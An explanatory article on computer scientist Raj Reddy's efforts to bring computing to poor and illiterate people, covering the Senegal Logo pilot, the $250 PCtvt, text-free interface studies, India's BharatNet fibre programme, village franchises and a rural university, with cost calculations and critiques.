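# Raj Reddy on AI and computing for the world's poor

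## Who Raj Reddy is and what he argues about technology and the poor

Raj Reddy (born 1937) is an Indian-American computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He helped pioneer speech recognition, in which a computer turns spoken words into text or commands. He shared the 1994 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Edward Feigenbaum. Since about 2000 he has spent much of his time on how computers and artificial intelligence (AI) could serve people who are poor or cannot read. Most of these people cannot use and benefit from information technology, and the gap between them and those who can is called the digital divide. Reddy argues that cheap devices, fast networks and machines that talk could close it.

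Reddy grew up in Katur, a farming village of about 500 people some 60 miles from Madras (now Chennai). The village had no electricity or running water. Paper was scarce during the Second World War, so the children learned their letters by writing in sand, as he recalls in Hsu's *Oral History of Raj Reddy* (2021). His family owned land and was probably the richest in the village. In Markoff's *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Raj Reddy* (2018), he remembers a drought when he always had food but many neighbours did not. Schooling in Katur ended after the primary years, so he moved to a nearby town at nine. He became the first in his family to earn a degree.

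Reddy began AI research at Stanford in 1963 and moved to Carnegie Mellon in 1969, where his group built a series of speech systems. Hearsay divided the work among separate programs for sounds, grammar, and the topic of the conversation. Each program posted its hypotheses on a shared "blackboard" for the others to test. Harpy searched a graph of possible sentences but followed only the most probable branches, perhaps 10% of them, and so ran almost in real time. Sphinx, which his student Kai-Fu Lee built in the 1980s, worked for any speaker, whereas earlier systems had usually been fitted to one voice.

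Reddy thinks of AI as a way to enhance people's mental capabilities. In Hsu's interview, he compared it to a car, which lets someone travel sixty miles in an hour instead of the four they could walk. He said AI should likewise make it easier to do whatever people now do with their brains. He told Hsu that he gave no serious thought to social implications until the 1990s, but three years earlier he had told Markoff that an interest in helping poor and illiterate people drew him to a research centre in Paris in the early 1980s. The Paris work certainly took place, so his interest must predate the 1990s, even if it was a sideline.

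### The Paris centre and the Senegal pilot

The French journalist and politician Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber founded the World Center for Computing and Human Resources with President François Mitterrand's support, and it opened in March 1982. Euchner (1983) writes in *Seymour Papert's 'Microworld'* that the center aimed to let developing countries "leapfrog" whole stages of development with microcomputers. One critic described the idea as "a computer in every hut". The planners expected microcomputers to soon cost as little as a portable television and respond to spoken commands. Both expectations reappeared in Reddy's own proposals twenty years later.

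Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, recruited Reddy. Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the centre, and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert brought Logo, a programming language for children. Reddy had just taken charge of Carnegie Mellon's new Robotics Institute, so he agreed to commute, spending a week or ten days in Paris each month without pay. Reddy says he was the centre's chief scientist. Euchner says Papert held that title until he resigned in November 1982, and Reddy most likely succeeded him.

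The best-documented project was in Dakar. Simonds (1984) reports in *Centre Mondial Informatique et Ressource Humaine International Actions* that four senior Senegalese educators trained for a month in the United States, and fifteen teachers then trained in Paris in the summer of 1982. That September, 60 children aged 9 to 11 began ten hours of Logo a week in a laboratory at the teacher-training college, while a second laboratory worked on versions of the software in Wolof and other African languages. The number of pupils later rose to 230, and in the spring of 1984 the teaching moved into four elementary schools. Simonds was the centre's director general and had an interest in reporting good news. He called the project a success in training staff, but wrote only that the question of whether the children had learned anything was open to evaluation.

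By then most of the founders had gone. Papert told Euchner that Servan-Schreiber's tight control had irritated officials from interested countries, including India, and that critics attacked the centre for accepting American computers when it could have bought French ones. The French government then moved the centre from its research ministry to its communications ministry without consulting Papert or Negroponte. Papert said the work in Senegal was going "at a snail's pace". OLPC News' *OLPC History*, a critical blog post, quotes a magazine article that describes the centre as a battlefield by the end of its first year. That description fits the management in Paris, but Simonds's figures show that the Dakar project was still growing after the resignations.

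The Senegal project later failed because of politics and the price of the computers, according to a New York Times story that the Taipei Times reprinted in August 2004. Reddy described more mundane problems to Hsu. Personal computers had only just come on the market, and somebody had to get them to Senegal, connect them to monitors, train teachers as well as pupils, and make sure the programs ran. The team had not planned for most of this. "We needed three decades," Reddy said of the technology in 2004. Cheaper computers and a sponsor less exposed to politics would have removed two of the obstacles, but the teachers would still have needed training.

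### The argument

Reddy's case for trying again starts with how much the poor could gain relative to what they have now. In the abstract of a talk from the mid-2000s, *The Role of Information Technologies in Emerging Economies*, he wrote that the 4 billion people who live on less than $2,000 a year have more to gain "in relative terms" from affordable information technology than the rich countries have. He later gave Hsu examples. A village offers fewer than 1,000 products for sale and an online shop over a million, so shopping online gives a villager a thousand times the choice. Someone who lives near a department store with 100,000 items gets ten times the choice. Wikipedia, by his count, has about 8 million articles in English and at most 70,000 in Telugu, his first language, so a person who reads only Telugu can read less than 1 per cent of what an English reader can.

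This is easy to accept as a claim about proportions. If better information about crop prices earns a farmer $50 a year, that is 5 per cent of an income of $1,000 but only 0.1 per cent of an income of $50,000. However, $50 is also the most the farmer could sensibly pay each year for the device, the connection and the electricity, and that may be too little to interest a seller.

Reddy argues that several divides keep the poor from these gains. He lists infrastructure, access, literacy, language, information and knowledge, jobs, health care, entertainment and demographics. *The Four Digital Divides* (Keniston, 2002) distinguishes the gap between rich and poor within a country, the gap between rich and poor countries, the gap between English speakers and everyone else, and the rise of a new digital elite inside developing countries. Reddy's list is closer to an engineer's list of faults than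 to Keniston's sorting of people into groups, so it implies that a village with a fibre cable but no software in its own language is still cut off.

His remedy is the four Cs: connectivity, computing (access to a device), capacity (the skills to use it) and content. One example of content is the Million Book Project. Reddy helped start the project, which put more than 1.5 million volumes online for free with partners in China, India and the United States, according to Hsu (2021) in *Meet 2021 CHM Fellow Honoree Raj Reddy*. Copyright prevented the project from including many of the books people most wanted.

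The four Cs do not cover the whole list of divides. Reddy hopes that jobs and health care will follow once the four are in place, but they also depend on employers, clinics and roads. He also did not plan for the four equally. According to a listener's notes on the talk, he expected skills and content to spread by themselves once people saw what the device could do. Dakar is evidence against that, since training was one of the things that took time there.

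*CMU Artificial Intelligence Sage Calls for IT for the Bottom Billion* (Mankin, 2007) reports that Reddy said in a 2007 lecture, "You can't be bound by charity." He argued that technology for billions of people had to be scalable and sustainable, which meant cheap enough for the poor to buy. Part of the reason is the total cost. At $250 each, the price he had in mind for his PCtvt, computers for 4 billion people would cost $1 trillion, and one for every household of five would still cost $200 billion. Donors do not have that much money, but a product that sells at a profit can keep spreading without them.

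Nederveen Pieterse (2010), in *Digital Capitalism and Development*, starts from the opposite observation, that digital capitalism does not go where profit margins are low, including rural areas and developing countries. On this view, development agencies talk of bridging the digital divide because the market has left a gap there.

Reddy has since moved some way towards this position. In 2018 he told Markoff that 2 billion people could never pay for a smartphone and that governments should give them one. In 2021 he wanted everybody to have a free laptop, phone and internet connection as a public service, like roads or water. This is compatible with his earlier view if "charity" means donations and not taxes, but the user no longer has to be a paying customer. His calculation for the free laptop suits rich countries better than poor ones. He put the pandemic's cost to the United States at a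 tenth of national income, and said that 1 per cent of that loss, or perhaps 5, would buy a laptop for every person. Five per cent comes to about $300 per American. In India, where income per head was then about $2,000, the same share would be $10 per person.

### The bottom of the pyramid

By the time Reddy took up the idea that the poor are a market, it was already known as the "bottom of the pyramid." Franklin Roosevelt had spoken of the forgotten man at the bottom of the economic pyramid in a 1932 radio address. C. K. Prahalad, a professor of business strategy at the University of Michigan, used the phrase to describe the poor as a market, first in a 2002 article with Stuart Hart and then in his 2004 book *The Fortune at the Bottom of the Pyramid*. In another 2002 article, Prahalad and Allen Hammond estimated the market at 4 billion people earning less than $2,000 a year, the same figure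 Reddy was using two years later. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute lists an October 2005 talk by Reddy with "the Bottom of the Pyramid" in its title.

Prahalad based his argument on what he called the poverty penalty: the poor often pay more than the rich for the same thing because they buy in tiny amounts from local monopolists. In his comparison of two districts of Bombay, slum dwellers paid 37 times as much for water as residents of a wealthy neighbourhood. He argued that a large company selling at low margins and high volume could undercut those prices, make a profit and leave its customers better off.

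Aneel Karnani, Prahalad's colleague at Michigan, disputed both the size of this market and its benefit to the poor in *The Mirage of Marketing to the Bottom of the Pyramid* (2007). Prahalad had written of 4 billion people living on less than $2 a day and a market of $13 trillion. Karnani used the World Bank's count of 2.7 billion people below that line, with average consumption of $1.25 a day, which makes a market of about $1.2 trillion at local purchasing power and only $0.3 trillion at the exchange rates a multinational company would face. People this poor spend most of their money on food and have little left for anything new. Karnani argued that they need more income, and that companies help them more by employing them or buying what they produce than by selling them more things.

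Prahalad replied that the poor are both producers and consumers. His book already included the Indian company ITC, which put internet-connected computers in villages so that soybean farmers could check prices and sell to it directly. In the 2009 edition he pointed to mobile phones, which companies were by then selling at a profit to a vast number of poor customers.

Karnani has the stronger case on the size of the market. Much of the disagreement comes from which income line is used, since $2,000 a year is about $5.50 a day, almost three times the $2 line, and the people between the two lines have most of the spending power. But the phones show that people with small incomes can still buy a product that saves a journey or brings in work. To be affordable, Reddy's devices likewise have to earn a poor household money or replace something it would have bought anyway.

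### Four billion, three billion or 739 million

Reddy and those who describe his work have given several figures for how many people he wants to reach. The last of Reddy's figures below comes from a Bay Area Science event notice, *Empowering Humanity Through Technology* (2021).

| Year | Number of people | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4 billion | Living on less than $2,000 a year |
| 2016 | 3 billion | Disconnected or semi-literate, at the bottom of the pyramid |
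| 2021 (Reddy to Hsu) | 2 to 3 billion | Illiterate or semi-literate |
| 2021 (event notice) | 2.5 billion | "Illiterate" |
| 2024 (UNESCO) | 739 million | Aged 15 or over and without basic literacy |

The fall from 4 billion to 2.5 billion does not measure progress, because the count was based first on income, then on connection, and then on the ability to read. The remedies also differ, since poor people need lower prices, people without a connection need a network, and people who cannot read need a machine they can talk to.

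The event notice gives a number more than three times UNESCO's because it uses "illiterate" for people Reddy calls "semi-literate", who know the letters and recognise some words but cannot follow a whole paragraph. The notice's figure is wrong on the usual definition, which sets a lower standard for literacy. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, counts as literate anyone who can read and write a short, simple statement about everyday life, and many countries simply ask people whether they can.

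Reddy's wider category is still real. The World Bank and its partners estimated in 2022 that even before the pandemic, 57 per cent of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read and understand a simple text. Many such children will be counted as literate when they grow up. But the estimate covers only children and does not establish a total of 2.5 billion.

If both totals are roughly right, about 1.8 billion of Reddy's 2.5 billion can read a little. Reddy told Hsu that people who cannot read can learn enough icons to telephone a grandson. Those who can also read a name, a price or a short message can do much more with an ordinary phone. Voice computing, which means using a computer only by speaking and listening, would improve on what they have. The argument that people are shut out without it applies mainly to UNESCO's 739 million.

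## The PCtvt: a $250 computer for people who cannot read

Reddy wanted to show that poor people would buy a computer if it did something they already paid for. The PCtvt, which he announced in 2004, was a personal computer that also worked as a television, video recorder, telephone and videophone. He aimed to sell it for $250 to poor people, including those who could not read.

### The device

The screen showed a grid of pictures, and the user chose one with a television remote control. A listener's notes on Reddy's talk *The Role of Information Technologies in Emerging Economies* list nine modes: television, video recorder, web, email, voicemail, video mail, text chat, telephone and videophone. No mode was more than two clicks away. The user could also switch between talking to one person and talking to many at once. Email and text chat require reading, but a household might include a schoolchild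 who could use them. Boyd adds in *Multi-purpose TV aids India* that literate users could use a keyboard and mouse.

The team wanted anyone who could use a television to learn to use the PCtvt in one minute, according to New Atlas' *A Computer for the world's 4 billion illiterate and poor people*. A thumb pad with icons replaced the keyboard, and videos replaced written help pages. In one of Boyd's examples, a farmer sends a webcam picture of a harmful insect to a local official, who replies with advice.

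TriGem, then South Korea's third-largest PC maker, agreed to supply prototypes. The Taipei Times reported that Microsoft offered a stripped-down Windows for far less than the commercial price after Reddy won over its chief technical officer, Craig Mundie. The Indian Institute of Science and the Indian Institute of Information Technology joined as partners, and Eric Brewer's group at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on long-distance wi-fi to connect the villages. Reddy hoped to start installing the first 100 prototypes in November 2004, mainly in India. siliconindia's *Raj Reddy to bring in low-cost PC revolution* (2004) reports that the project received a $3.4 million grant from the US National Science Foundation. The grant probably paid for a wider Berkeley programme, since the article then describes students and faculty there.

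*Digital Device Convergence* (2004), a blog post, objected early on that press coverage of the plan had left out the power supply, and proposed a machine that could run on anything from 70 to 300 volts, a battery, a hand crank or a bicycle generator. Brewer told Boyd that his group was designing for places where the power comes and goes and computers "just get turned off for no reason". But that work was on the network, and a desktop computer that loses power also stops working as a telephone.

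### Why a user who cannot read needs more computing power

Reddy argued that a simple computer for poor people has to be a powerful one. People who cannot read need sound and pictures to do what others can do with text, such as sending a short message or looking things up on a help page. A minute of speech is about 150 words, which takes up roughly 1 kilobyte as text, 100 kilobytes as telephone-quality sound and 2,000 kilobytes as low-quality video. Boyd reports the team's estimate that a computer for an illiterate person needs more memory and 100 times the computing power of one for a person with a PhD.

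Reddy added the price in an interview with Mitra (2007), in *The Education Problem*. A villager, he said, needs 100 times more computing at a tenth of the cost, which is a thousandfold improvement in what a dollar buys. Mankin reports the same two figures from his lecture that November, where they applied to icon and speech interfaces. The calculation is short:

100 × 10 = 1,000 ≈ 2¹⁰

A thousandfold gain therefore takes about ten doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, that takes 15 years, and the villager's machine arrives in 2022. If it doubles every two years, the machine arrives in 2027.

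The factor of 100 looks like a rule of thumb, and it fits the PCtvt badly. The PCtvt ran on an ordinary desktop PC, and the team told Boyd that the project was possible only because PCs had become much cheaper and already had sound and video built in. An ordinary PC of 2004 could play a film and record a message. Understanding an illiterate user's speech in any of dozens of languages was a much harder problem, and the 2007 figure makes more sense as an estimate for that.

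### Whether poor people could pay

Reddy expected even very poor people to spend about 5 per cent of a year's income on a device that entertained them. He wanted to reach people earning up to $2,000 a year, and 5 per cent of $2,000 is $100. The PCtvt's price of $250 is 12.5 per cent of $2,000, and a buyer would need to earn $5,000 a year for it to be 5 per cent. A reader commenting on *Bridging the Digital Divide With PCtvt?*, a Slashdot post by maddu, objected that someone living on a dollar a day would have to spend two thirds of a year's income on the device.

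Reddy told Boyd that he hoped to lease the PCtvt for about $10 a month, or $120 a year. The table compares both prices with his two income levels and with the incomes of some real households. *Text-Free User Interfaces for Illiterate and Semiliterate Users* (Medhi, Sagar and Toyama, 2007) describes work with families in three Bangalore slums, where the average household income was about $18 to $67 a month.

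| Yearly income | 5% of income | $250 purchase, share of income | $120 yearly lease, share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (one person) | $100 | 12.5% | 6% |
| $365 (one person, a dollar a day) | $18 | 68% | 33% |
| $804 (Bangalore household, top of range) | $40 | 31% | 15% |
| $216 (Bangalore household, bottom of range) | $11 | 116% | 56% |

The lease comes close to Reddy's 5 per cent only for people at the $2,000 limit. The owner also needs 25 months of payments just to recover the $250, not counting repairs, defaults or network costs. By 2007 Reddy had accepted part of this, telling Mitra that people on a dollar a day could afford neither a computer nor a data connection.

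New Atlas describes the PCtvt as a machine that a poor village could share, which would make it affordable. If 25 households split the price, each pays $10, which is within 5 per cent of income even for the poorest Bangalore families. But sharing takes away much of the entertainment that was supposed to sell the PCtvt, because one machine cannot be every household's television in the evening. Neighbours can also overhear video messages. Reddy's abstract for the talk describes a different buyer, a family that was about to buy a television and would pay a little extra for a PCtvt.

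The $250 price was also a target. The listener's undated notes describe a $500 machine made of standard parts, with a tuner card, a telephone handset and a webcam, that would sell for about $600 in American shops. At $500, every percentage in the purchase column doubles. According to New Atlas, the team aimed to get below $250 in 2007, so it was probably counting on falling component prices and large orders to halve the cost. Rediff India Abroad's *Connecting People* gives a target of 10,000 rupees, then roughly $220.

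### Entertainment as the killer app

Tom Kalil, a science adviser at Berkeley, told the New York Times that entertainment was the PCtvt's killer app, the one use that would make people willing to pay for it. He said it would "smuggle" something more sophisticated into the home. A family would rent the machine for television and films and later discover video mail and advice on crops.

Reddy told Mitra that his sister had owned the only television in their village thirty years earlier, and that he now saw 40 houses with one. He said that people with nothing to do in the evenings would give up their third meal of the day for entertainment. In an article that Polinchock reposted in 2005, N. Balakrishnan of the Indian Institute of Science similarly argued that India had more televisions than telephones because entertainment was a key driver.

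All of this is evidence that people want televisions, but not that a family would pay extra for the computer inside one or use it for anything besides entertainment. A family that already had a television would gain little entertainment from a PCtvt, and a family without one could buy an ordinary set. Few of the Bangalore households had a television, so wanting one often did not lead to owning one.

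Balakrishnan's comparison has also held up poorly. Telephones were scarce in India partly because lines were few and expensive. Once mobile calls became cheap, people quickly bought phones to communicate, and later used them for films and music. The country now has more than a billion mobile connections.

When Mitra asked Reddy in 2007 to name the killer app, he said entertainment, education and health care, with communication underlying them all. Later in the conversation, he agreed with her that a livelihood came first and moved entertainment to second place.

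### Tests of text-free interfaces

The PCtvt team does not seem to have published any tests of its screen with people who could not read, but researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Bangalore ran such tests on similar software.

Medhi and her colleagues spent more than 180 hours with about 80 people in the three slums, most of them women who worked as domestic servants. They built a job-search program and a city map, both almost without text, and redesigned each at least eight times. The women misunderstood many pictures that seemed obvious to the designers. They took the standard symbol for a house to be a village hut, and could not see why an employer would live in one. They thought a drawing of a kitchen meant the room rather than cooking until the designers added steam and running water. They could not understand a grid of ticks and crosses showing which rooms needed which chores. Numerals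 worked because most people could already recognise them.

In the formal test of the job-search program, four individuals and two groups of five had to find the best-paid job in a neighbourhood and report the employer's address. None could use a text version, even with prompting. With pictures, voice and spoken help, three of the four individuals and both groups completed the task. Without the spoken help, only one group did. Three other people tried the map, and all did far better with it than with a commercial map of the city, on which they could not find the landmarks.

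The numbers are too small for statistics, as Medhi and colleagues acknowledge, but the failure of the text version is still convincing because it was total. The study also supports two parts of Reddy's design. Help that users could hear made a large difference, and people in groups were bolder and taught each other, which favours a shared machine. But the researchers had set out to build something a beginner could use without assistance, and they wrote that they had not succeeded.

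Prasad, Medhi and colleagues, in *Exploring the Feasibility of Video Mail for Illiterate Users* (2008), tested something even closer to the PCtvt. They first left a computer for six weeks with about thirty cleaning and maintenance staff, who could send messages as text, drawings, sound or video. Video was the most popular format, and some people used it to pass a song around. But the choice of formats confused some of the staff, so the final version offered only video.

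Twenty people from the Bangalore slums then tried this version at home. After a demonstration, each set up an account, watched a message and sent a reply, which took 5 to 20 minutes. Ten days later, 19 of them came back and did a similar task in 5 to 10 minutes. They relied heavily on a recorded assistant throughout. Many talked back to the welcome message as if it were a live call, even after several replays. People also did not see why they should press "stop" when they had finished speaking.

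These results are encouraging for video mail but cast doubt on the one-minute target. Users needed several minutes and a lot of help with a program that did one thing, while the PCtvt had nine modes, including live and recorded versions of the same kind of conversation. Prasad and colleagues suggested that an always-on appliance might suit such users better, and in that respect Reddy's comparison with a television was a good one.

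### What became of the PCtvt

Boyd wrote that limited trials would begin that month in the south Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. No published results have come to light, and there is no sign the PCtvt ever went on sale. The trials may have been very small or never have started. According to the listener's notes, Reddy's friends in India, who were developing the hardware, kept telling him they were one week away from being ready for testing.

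Carnegie Mellon University's list of Reddy's talks includes titles that mention the PCtvt in August 2004 and May 2005, and a "multifunction information appliance" in August 2005. Polinchock heard him present the device that September. No later titles on the list mention it. TriGem, the project's manufacturer, went into court receivership in South Korea in 2005, when the project should have been moving from prototypes to production.

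In March 2007 Reddy told Mitra that the computing problem "is being solved, by people like Negroponte and the $100 laptop". He had turned to connectivity, now his first priority. But he said an illiterate villager would spend nothing on a computer, whether it cost $100, $50 or $10, without seeing its value.

### The Simputer, the $100 laptop and the phone

From the start, sceptics had compared the PCtvt with the Simputer, an Indian handheld computer for the poor. Techdirt's *Yet Another Computer Device For The Masses* (2004) called the Simputer overhyped and years late. It added that a PCtvt at about the same price would leave less money for hardware, because Reddy had chosen Microsoft's software over Linux, which is free.

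The Simputer's designers had planned to sell it for about $200. IT World Canada reported that in about 2002, more than a year after the prototype, only 150 had reached the intended users and the price was nearer $300. The factory needed large orders to bring the price down to $200, but few customers would order at $300. Vijay Chandru, a co-founder of the company selling it, said the company needed at least 10,000 machines in use just to refine the applications, and "for that you need deep pockets". The PCtvt had the same problem because its price also depended on volume.

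Nicholas Negroponte, Reddy's former colleague in Paris, tried to solve this by selling to governments in bulk. In 2005, his One Laptop per Child project announced a $100 laptop for schoolchildren. The machine cost nearly $200 when production began in 2007. Negroponte had hoped to ship 100 million or more, but the project eventually shipped about 3 million. Peru was the largest customer, with more than 800,000.

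The Inter-American Development Bank evaluated the Peruvian laptops in a randomised trial in rural primary schools. After about 15 months, pupils with laptops were no better at mathematics or reading than pupils without them, though they did somewhat better on tests of general reasoning. A ten-year follow-up found no effect on whether pupils finished school or went to university. The pupils with laptops were better at using computers, but their teachers had made little use of the laptops in class. Peru had found the money that Reddy thought no donor could provide, but the teaching was still missing, as it had been in Dakar.

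Meanwhile, phones became cheap without any such project. In 2023 Reliance Jio, India's largest mobile operator, launched a keypad phone for 999 rupees, about $12, that can stream films and make payments. That is 3 per cent of a year's income at a dollar a day, well inside Reddy's limit. The matching plan cost about $1.50 for four weeks, so the phone and plan together cost about $32 in the first year, or 9 per cent of that income. This is above the limit, but the PCtvt would have cost 68 per cent, not counting a connection.

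The phone also did not need most of the thousandfold improvement. It is certainly not 100 times as powerful as a PC of 2007. A small screen and a chip with built-in video playback are enough, because distant data centres do the heavier work. It runs on a battery, which solves much of the electricity problem, and a family can buy one just to make calls.

The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, estimated in 2025 that 4.7 billion people use the internet on their own phone. Another 3.1 billion live in areas with mobile broadband coverage but do not use it. In the GSMA's surveys in poorer countries, the main reasons people give are the price of a handset and difficulty with reading and digital skills.

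## Fibre networks, businesses and education for villages

After connectivity became his first priority, Reddy wanted the Indian government to run optical fibre to every village and let people use it for free. A fibre cable can carry far more data than a village is likely to need, so extra use costs very little once the cable is laid.

### The case for free bandwidth

Reddy told Mitra that fibre to a village costs 1 per cent as much as a road to it. India was already building the roads, and he thought it should pay for the fibre first. Officials answered that private companies should build the network. Reddy expected companies to charge too much, and he pointed out that the government builds the roads, while private firms sell the cars and run the petrol stations. If bandwidth were free, firms could likewise sell villagers cheap services over it.

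India's later spending gives a rough check on Reddy's figure of 1 per cent. The *Performance Audit on BharatNet* (2026) by CAG, India's national auditor, lists state budgets for fibre and its equipment that range from about 180,000 rupees per kilometre in Andhra Pradesh to 930,000 in mountainous Sikkim. The government's village road programme approved in 2024 allows about 11 million rupees per kilometre. Fibre therefore costs roughly 2 to 8 per cent as much as a road, which is more than Reddy said but still cheap.

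He had a similar plan for Africa, where he said $1 billion would link every population centre by fibre or wireless. At his rate of $5,000 a mile, $1 billion buys 200,000 miles. The same length would cost $20 billion in the United States at $100,000 a mile, a difference he attributed to wages. His African price looks far too low. *Fiber Optic Cables Connect Africa to Digital Economy*, from IFC, the World Bank's private-investment arm, gives $15,000 to $30,000 per kilometre of installed cable, or $24,000 to $48,000 a mile. At that price, 200,000 miles would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

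Reddy also leaves electricity, upkeep and the last connection from the cable to people's homes out of his calculation. The World Bank (2019) estimated that bringing another 1.1 billion Africans online by 2030 would cost about $100 billion. Its plan needed at least 250,000 kilometres of fibre, somewhat less than Reddy's 320,000, and nearly 250,000 mobile base stations. At IFC's prices, that much fibre would cost less than a tenth of the $100 billion.

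When Reddy presented the idea to the World Bank, staff told him that they lent to countries, not continents, and that each country would have to apply. He then set out to persuade heads of state. Five years after he started, he told Mitra that the project was "going as slow as it possibly can".

### What happened when India built the network

In October 2011 the Indian government approved the network now called BharatNet. The state would lay fibre from the headquarters of each block, a subdivision of a district, to about 250,000 village councils. Any telecom company could then use it on equal terms. This is close to Reddy's division of labour, except that users pay. The money comes from a 5 per cent levy on telecom companies' revenue.

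| | Plan | Result by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, with taxes | 485 billion rupees | 399 billion rupees (about $4.5 billion) |
| Village councils ready for service | About 250,000 within three years | 218,910 after fourteen years |
| Councils with a working connection | All | 33.2% of those ready for service |
| Spending on the last link to users | 41 billion rupees | 4 billion rupees |
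| Income as a share of upkeep | 100% within five years | 1.2% (2024–25) |

The programme stayed within budget partly because it spent so little on the last link. A council also usually covers two or three villages, so even a working connection at its office can be some distance from many of the people it is meant for.

Later figures are similar. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Review of the Performance of Schemes/Projects under Digital Bharat Nidhi* (2026) reports that 78,899 of India's 264,000 village councils had a working connection in February 2026. The government's count was 80,472 by August, according to *India Internet Users Cross 109 Crore, BharatNet Expands* (2026). The senior civil servant in charge had told the committee that the first two phases "did not achieve the level of success that they were intended to".

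Most of the problems were with maintenance. Power failures made up 64 per cent of reported faults, but engineers usually fixed them within a day. Broken cables made up only 15 per cent but took 17 days on average to repair, so they caused almost half of the time offline. Crews laying water pipes often cut the fibre. In most states the cable ran in a single line, so one cut disconnected every council beyond it. When CAG's auditors visited 131 councils, 65 had no working connection and none had fibre connections to homes.

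The auditors also calculated that villages used only 17.9 per cent of the available bandwidth. However, they counted capacity at every council ready for service, including the two thirds that were offline. If all the traffic came from the working third, those councils used about 54 per cent of their share. This suggests that much of the low use was due to faults, and less of it to lack of interest than the overall figure implies.

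In 2020–21 the government gave its own offices free internet over BharatNet, and the number of connections rose from 35,000 to 494,000. It fell to 229,000 within a year of the offer ending. Price clearly matters, as Reddy said, but about 62 per cent of these users were government offices, not villagers. Public funds covered almost all of the 16.8 billion rupees spent on upkeep in 2024–25, so the state would have lost little income by making the network free to everyone.

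Results depended heavily on who ran the network. In Punjab and Bihar, private contractors built it and had to maintain it for seven years, and the government held back part of their pay until the connections had worked for a year. About 90 per cent of councils there were online, compared with 40 per cent where state governments ran the network and 11 per cent where state-owned companies ran it. Gujarat's government also had more than 90 per cent of councils online. It gave the equipment its own power supply and batteries, and persuaded village heads not to switch off the electricity. Private firms were much less willing to invest in the network themselves. In 2021 the government invited them to help extend it, with a subsidy of up to 190 billion rupees, but none bid.

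Most villagers who got online did so by phone. *Rural Internet Penetration Rises to 48.31 Per 100 Population* (2026) reports 48 internet subscriptions for every 100 rural Indians, or more than 400 million in total. BharatNet had fewer than 1 million active home connections, but mobile operators lease some of its fibre, so it also helps people without one.

The government has now started again with a larger programme, which Free Press Journal's *BharatNet Connects 2.14 Lakh Gram Panchayats* puts at $16.9 billion. The new cables run in rings, so if one breaks, data can travel the other way round. Contractors must maintain them for ten years, and local entrepreneurs will earn a share of the revenue for connecting homes. The target is 15 million home connections.

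### Jobs and village franchises

Reddy came to accept that earning a living was the most important use of a network connection, followed by entertainment, then education and health care. When he was a child, sick villagers had to travel ten miles by cart to see a doctor. He imagined replacing that trip with a video call to the doctor and a pharmacist. IIIT, the institute that houses the Raj Reddy Center in Hyderabad, says the center now works on village health services of this kind, including an app that screens children for heart conditions.

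Mitra suggested that the killer app was microcredit, very small loans to poor people who cannot borrow from a bank. Reddy said this was "exactly the wrong type of thing", because the borrower owes the money, with interest at 18 per cent, even if the business fails. He wanted "micro equity", in which an investor puts in money for a share of the profits and loses it if there are none. Reddy adds in *Micro-Franchise For Venture Investment* (Mitra, 2007) that most villagers do not know how to apply for a loan, and that microloans are too small for a business such as a taxi service, which might need $10,000.

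The evidence on microcredit partly supports him. The Financial Access Initiative's *What we know so far* (2015) reviews nine randomised trials and concludes that microcredit does not clearly reduce poverty. It sometimes raises business profits and can improve borrowers' lives, but rarely dramatically, and some borrowers get into trouble.

Reddy's alternative was the village franchise. Someone who wanted to grow flowers or open a restaurant would join an organised chain, much as a McDonald's owner does, working eight hours a day and learning for four. He told Mitra that the owner would keep 60 per cent of the profits, and that four partners would supply knowledge, money, management and marketing and take 10 per cent each.

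Mitra liked the franchise but objected to the equity, because investors usually make money by selling their stake and nobody would buy a stake in a village flower farm. Reddy replied that the investors would never sell. Private companies such as Mars and Bose pay their owners out of profits, and village businesses could do the same "forever".

This answers the objection in principle, but 10 per cent is very little for the partner who supplies the money. Suppose a taxi costs $10,000. To recover that in ten years without interest, the investor needs $1,000 a year, so the taxi must make a profit of $10,000 a year. Few village businesses earn back their whole cost every year, and the successful ones would also have to cover losses on the failures. In Mitra's version, one company fills all four roles. If it took all four of Reddy's shares, or 40 per cent, the taxi would need to make a profit of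 only $2,500 a year for the company to recover the same sum, but the company would also have to pay for training and marketing.

The investor would also have to know the profit. A lender only needs to check whether the borrower has paid, but a partner in a cash business with no proper accounts has to trust the owner's figures. A franchise that supplies the seeds and sells the flowers can at least see most of the money, which is a good reason to combine the two ideas, as Reddy did.

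### A university for the best pupil in each village

Reddy's education plans began with a failed experiment, a master's degree in information technology that he started in about 2002. It was open to graduates in any subject who passed an entrance test. He told Mitra that only people from cities got in, because village applicants could not understand the questions, which were in English. He estimated the chance of going to college at 1 in 5 for a city child, 1 in 20 for a village child, and 1 in 200 for a village child whose parents had no education.

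Reddy concluded that colleges should admit the "local best" instead of the "national best". A pupil who has had 100 hours of mathematics will score higher than an equally clever one who has had 30, so a national examination partly measures how much teaching pupils have had. He wanted colleges to admit whoever came top in a village or in a group of 50,000 people, whatever their marks.

Such students would start at very different levels, so ordinary lectures would not suit them. Reddy told Mitra he would begin with primary-school English and mathematics and let each student work through short units on a computer, with one mentor for every ten students. Nobody could move on without scoring 95 per cent, even if catching up took five years. Food, lodging and tuition would cost 120,000 rupees a year. Reddy told Mitra this was about $2,000, but it was nearer $2,700 at the time. Students would borrow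 the money, with a "money back guarantee" if they did not get a good job.

In 2008 the state of Andhra Pradesh founded Rajiv Gandhi University of Knowledge Technologies, with Reddy as its first chancellor. It took pupils at about 16, after their Class 10 examination, for a six-year course leading to an engineering degree. The three original campuses had room for about 6,000 new students a year. The planners expected 60 to 70 per cent to come from rural areas, and every student was to have a laptop.

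Admission normally depends on Class 10 marks, with extra points for pupils from government schools. This policy is milder than taking the best pupil from every village, but it avoids the entrance test that had kept villagers out of the master's degree. Girls have taken most of the places in recent years.

The university's effect on its graduates is harder to judge. The first engineers finished in 2014, and the campuses publicise the jobs that graduates get at software companies. But these students were among the best in the state at 16, and many would have done well elsewhere. Nobody seems to have compared them with pupils who narrowly missed a place, which would be the fair comparison.

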